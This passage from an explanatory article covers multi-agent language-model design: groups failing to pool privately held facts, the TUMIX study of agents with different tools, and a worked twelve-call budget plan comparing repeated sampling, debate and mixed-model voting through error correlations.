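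Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time on shared information than on facts that only one member had.

The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent when every agent had to disclose everything it knew in the first round. A less demanding procedure raised accuracy to 80.0 percent. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

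Li, Naito and Shirado kept only generated tasks that agents usually failed without the missing facts, so an ordinary division of documents should do less damage. Still, if all the documents fit into one prompt, the designer should compare any divided group with a single agent that reads everything. Division makes more sense when the material is too much for one agent or the designer wants an independent check. For example, *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025) describes a debate in which one agent starts from retrieved documents and another from what the model learned in training. Such a debate can expose a conflict that two agents with the same documents might both overlook.

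### Giving agents different tools

Agents with different tools can gather different evidence. *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 15 agents built on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some reasoned only in text, while others wrote and ran code, searched the web, or did both. The agents read one another's answers and revised their own for at least two rounds, until a language model judged that they could stop.

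On 2,500 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the group got 32.3 percent right. Merging repeated answers from one strong agent gave 29.3 percent, and a majority vote gave 28.4 percent. Both alternatives also had access to code and search and used about the same number of calls, so tool access or extra calls alone don't explain the gain. But the instructions differed as well as the tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

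At least one agent had the right answer on 65 percent or more of the questions, yet final accuracy reached only about 34 percent, even with extra computation. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, but the group clearly failed to recognise many others. Repeated revision also reduced the share of questions with at least one right answer from round to round. Adding more kinds of agent beyond about twelve brought little benefit.

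### A plan for twelve calls

Suppose a designer can make twelve model calls per question and has three models, A, B and C. The table shows three ways to use the calls.

| Design | First answers | Later calls | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 12 from the best model | None | Vote |
| Debate among copies | 4 from the best model | 8, for two rounds of revision | Vote |
| Mixed group | 4 from each of three models | None | Vote |

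The designer can compare them on a pilot set of about 200 questions with known answers that resemble the real ones.

1. Collect four separate answers from each model. This is already the mixed group, and it shows which model is best.
2. Collect eight more answers from the best model, which completes the repeated sampling.
3. Take four of the best model's answers and run two rounds of debate.
4. Calculate the error correlations within and between models, the accuracy of each design, and how often at least one of the twelve first answers is right.

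The designs share answers, so the pilot takes 28 calls per question instead of 36, for a total of 5,600 calls. The designer should also record how many tokens each design uses, because debating agents read one another's messages and so use more per call.

Suppose model A is right 75 percent of the time, B 70 percent and C 68 percent. The correlation between errors is 0.8 for two answers from the same model and 0.4 for two from different models. Twelve answers from A therefore give 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 effective votes. In a mixed group with four answers from each model, 18 of the 66 pairs come from the same model, so the average correlation is (18 × 0.8 + 48 × 0.4) / 66 ≈ 0.51, which gives about 1.8 effective votes.

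The mixed group has 1.5 times as many effective votes as the copies of A, but its members are right only 71 percent of the time on average. For two-option questions, the normal approximation used earlier predicts an accuracy of about 73 percent for the mixed group and 74 percent for the copies of A. The designer therefore has to look at the measured accuracies as well as the correlations.

Suppose the mixed group is right and the copies wrong on 22 of the 200 questions, and the reverse is true on 10. Chance alone would produce a difference of about the square root of the two counts' sum, √(22 + 10) ≈ 5.7. The actual difference of 12 is just over twice that, so the mixed group is probably better. The winner of several comparisons may partly have been lucky, so the designer should confirm the result on new questions.

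The designer can use the other pilot results to improve the winning design. If the vote is right on 74 percent of questions but at least one answer is right on 90 percent, the group has the right answer and fails to choose it on 16 percent of questions. The designer could then collect eleven answers and use the twelfth call for a judge that chooses among them. If all twelve answers are wrong on most of the questions the group misses, neither a judge nor a filter can help much, and the agents need other documents or tools. Li, Naito and Shirado's procedure for sharing facts takes twelve calls with four agents, so the designer can test it against twelve answers from an agent that has all the documents.

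If debate does no better than repeated sampling with the same amount of compute, the designer should drop it. If four answers from model A do as well as twelve from any model or mix of models, the other eight calls are unnecessary.
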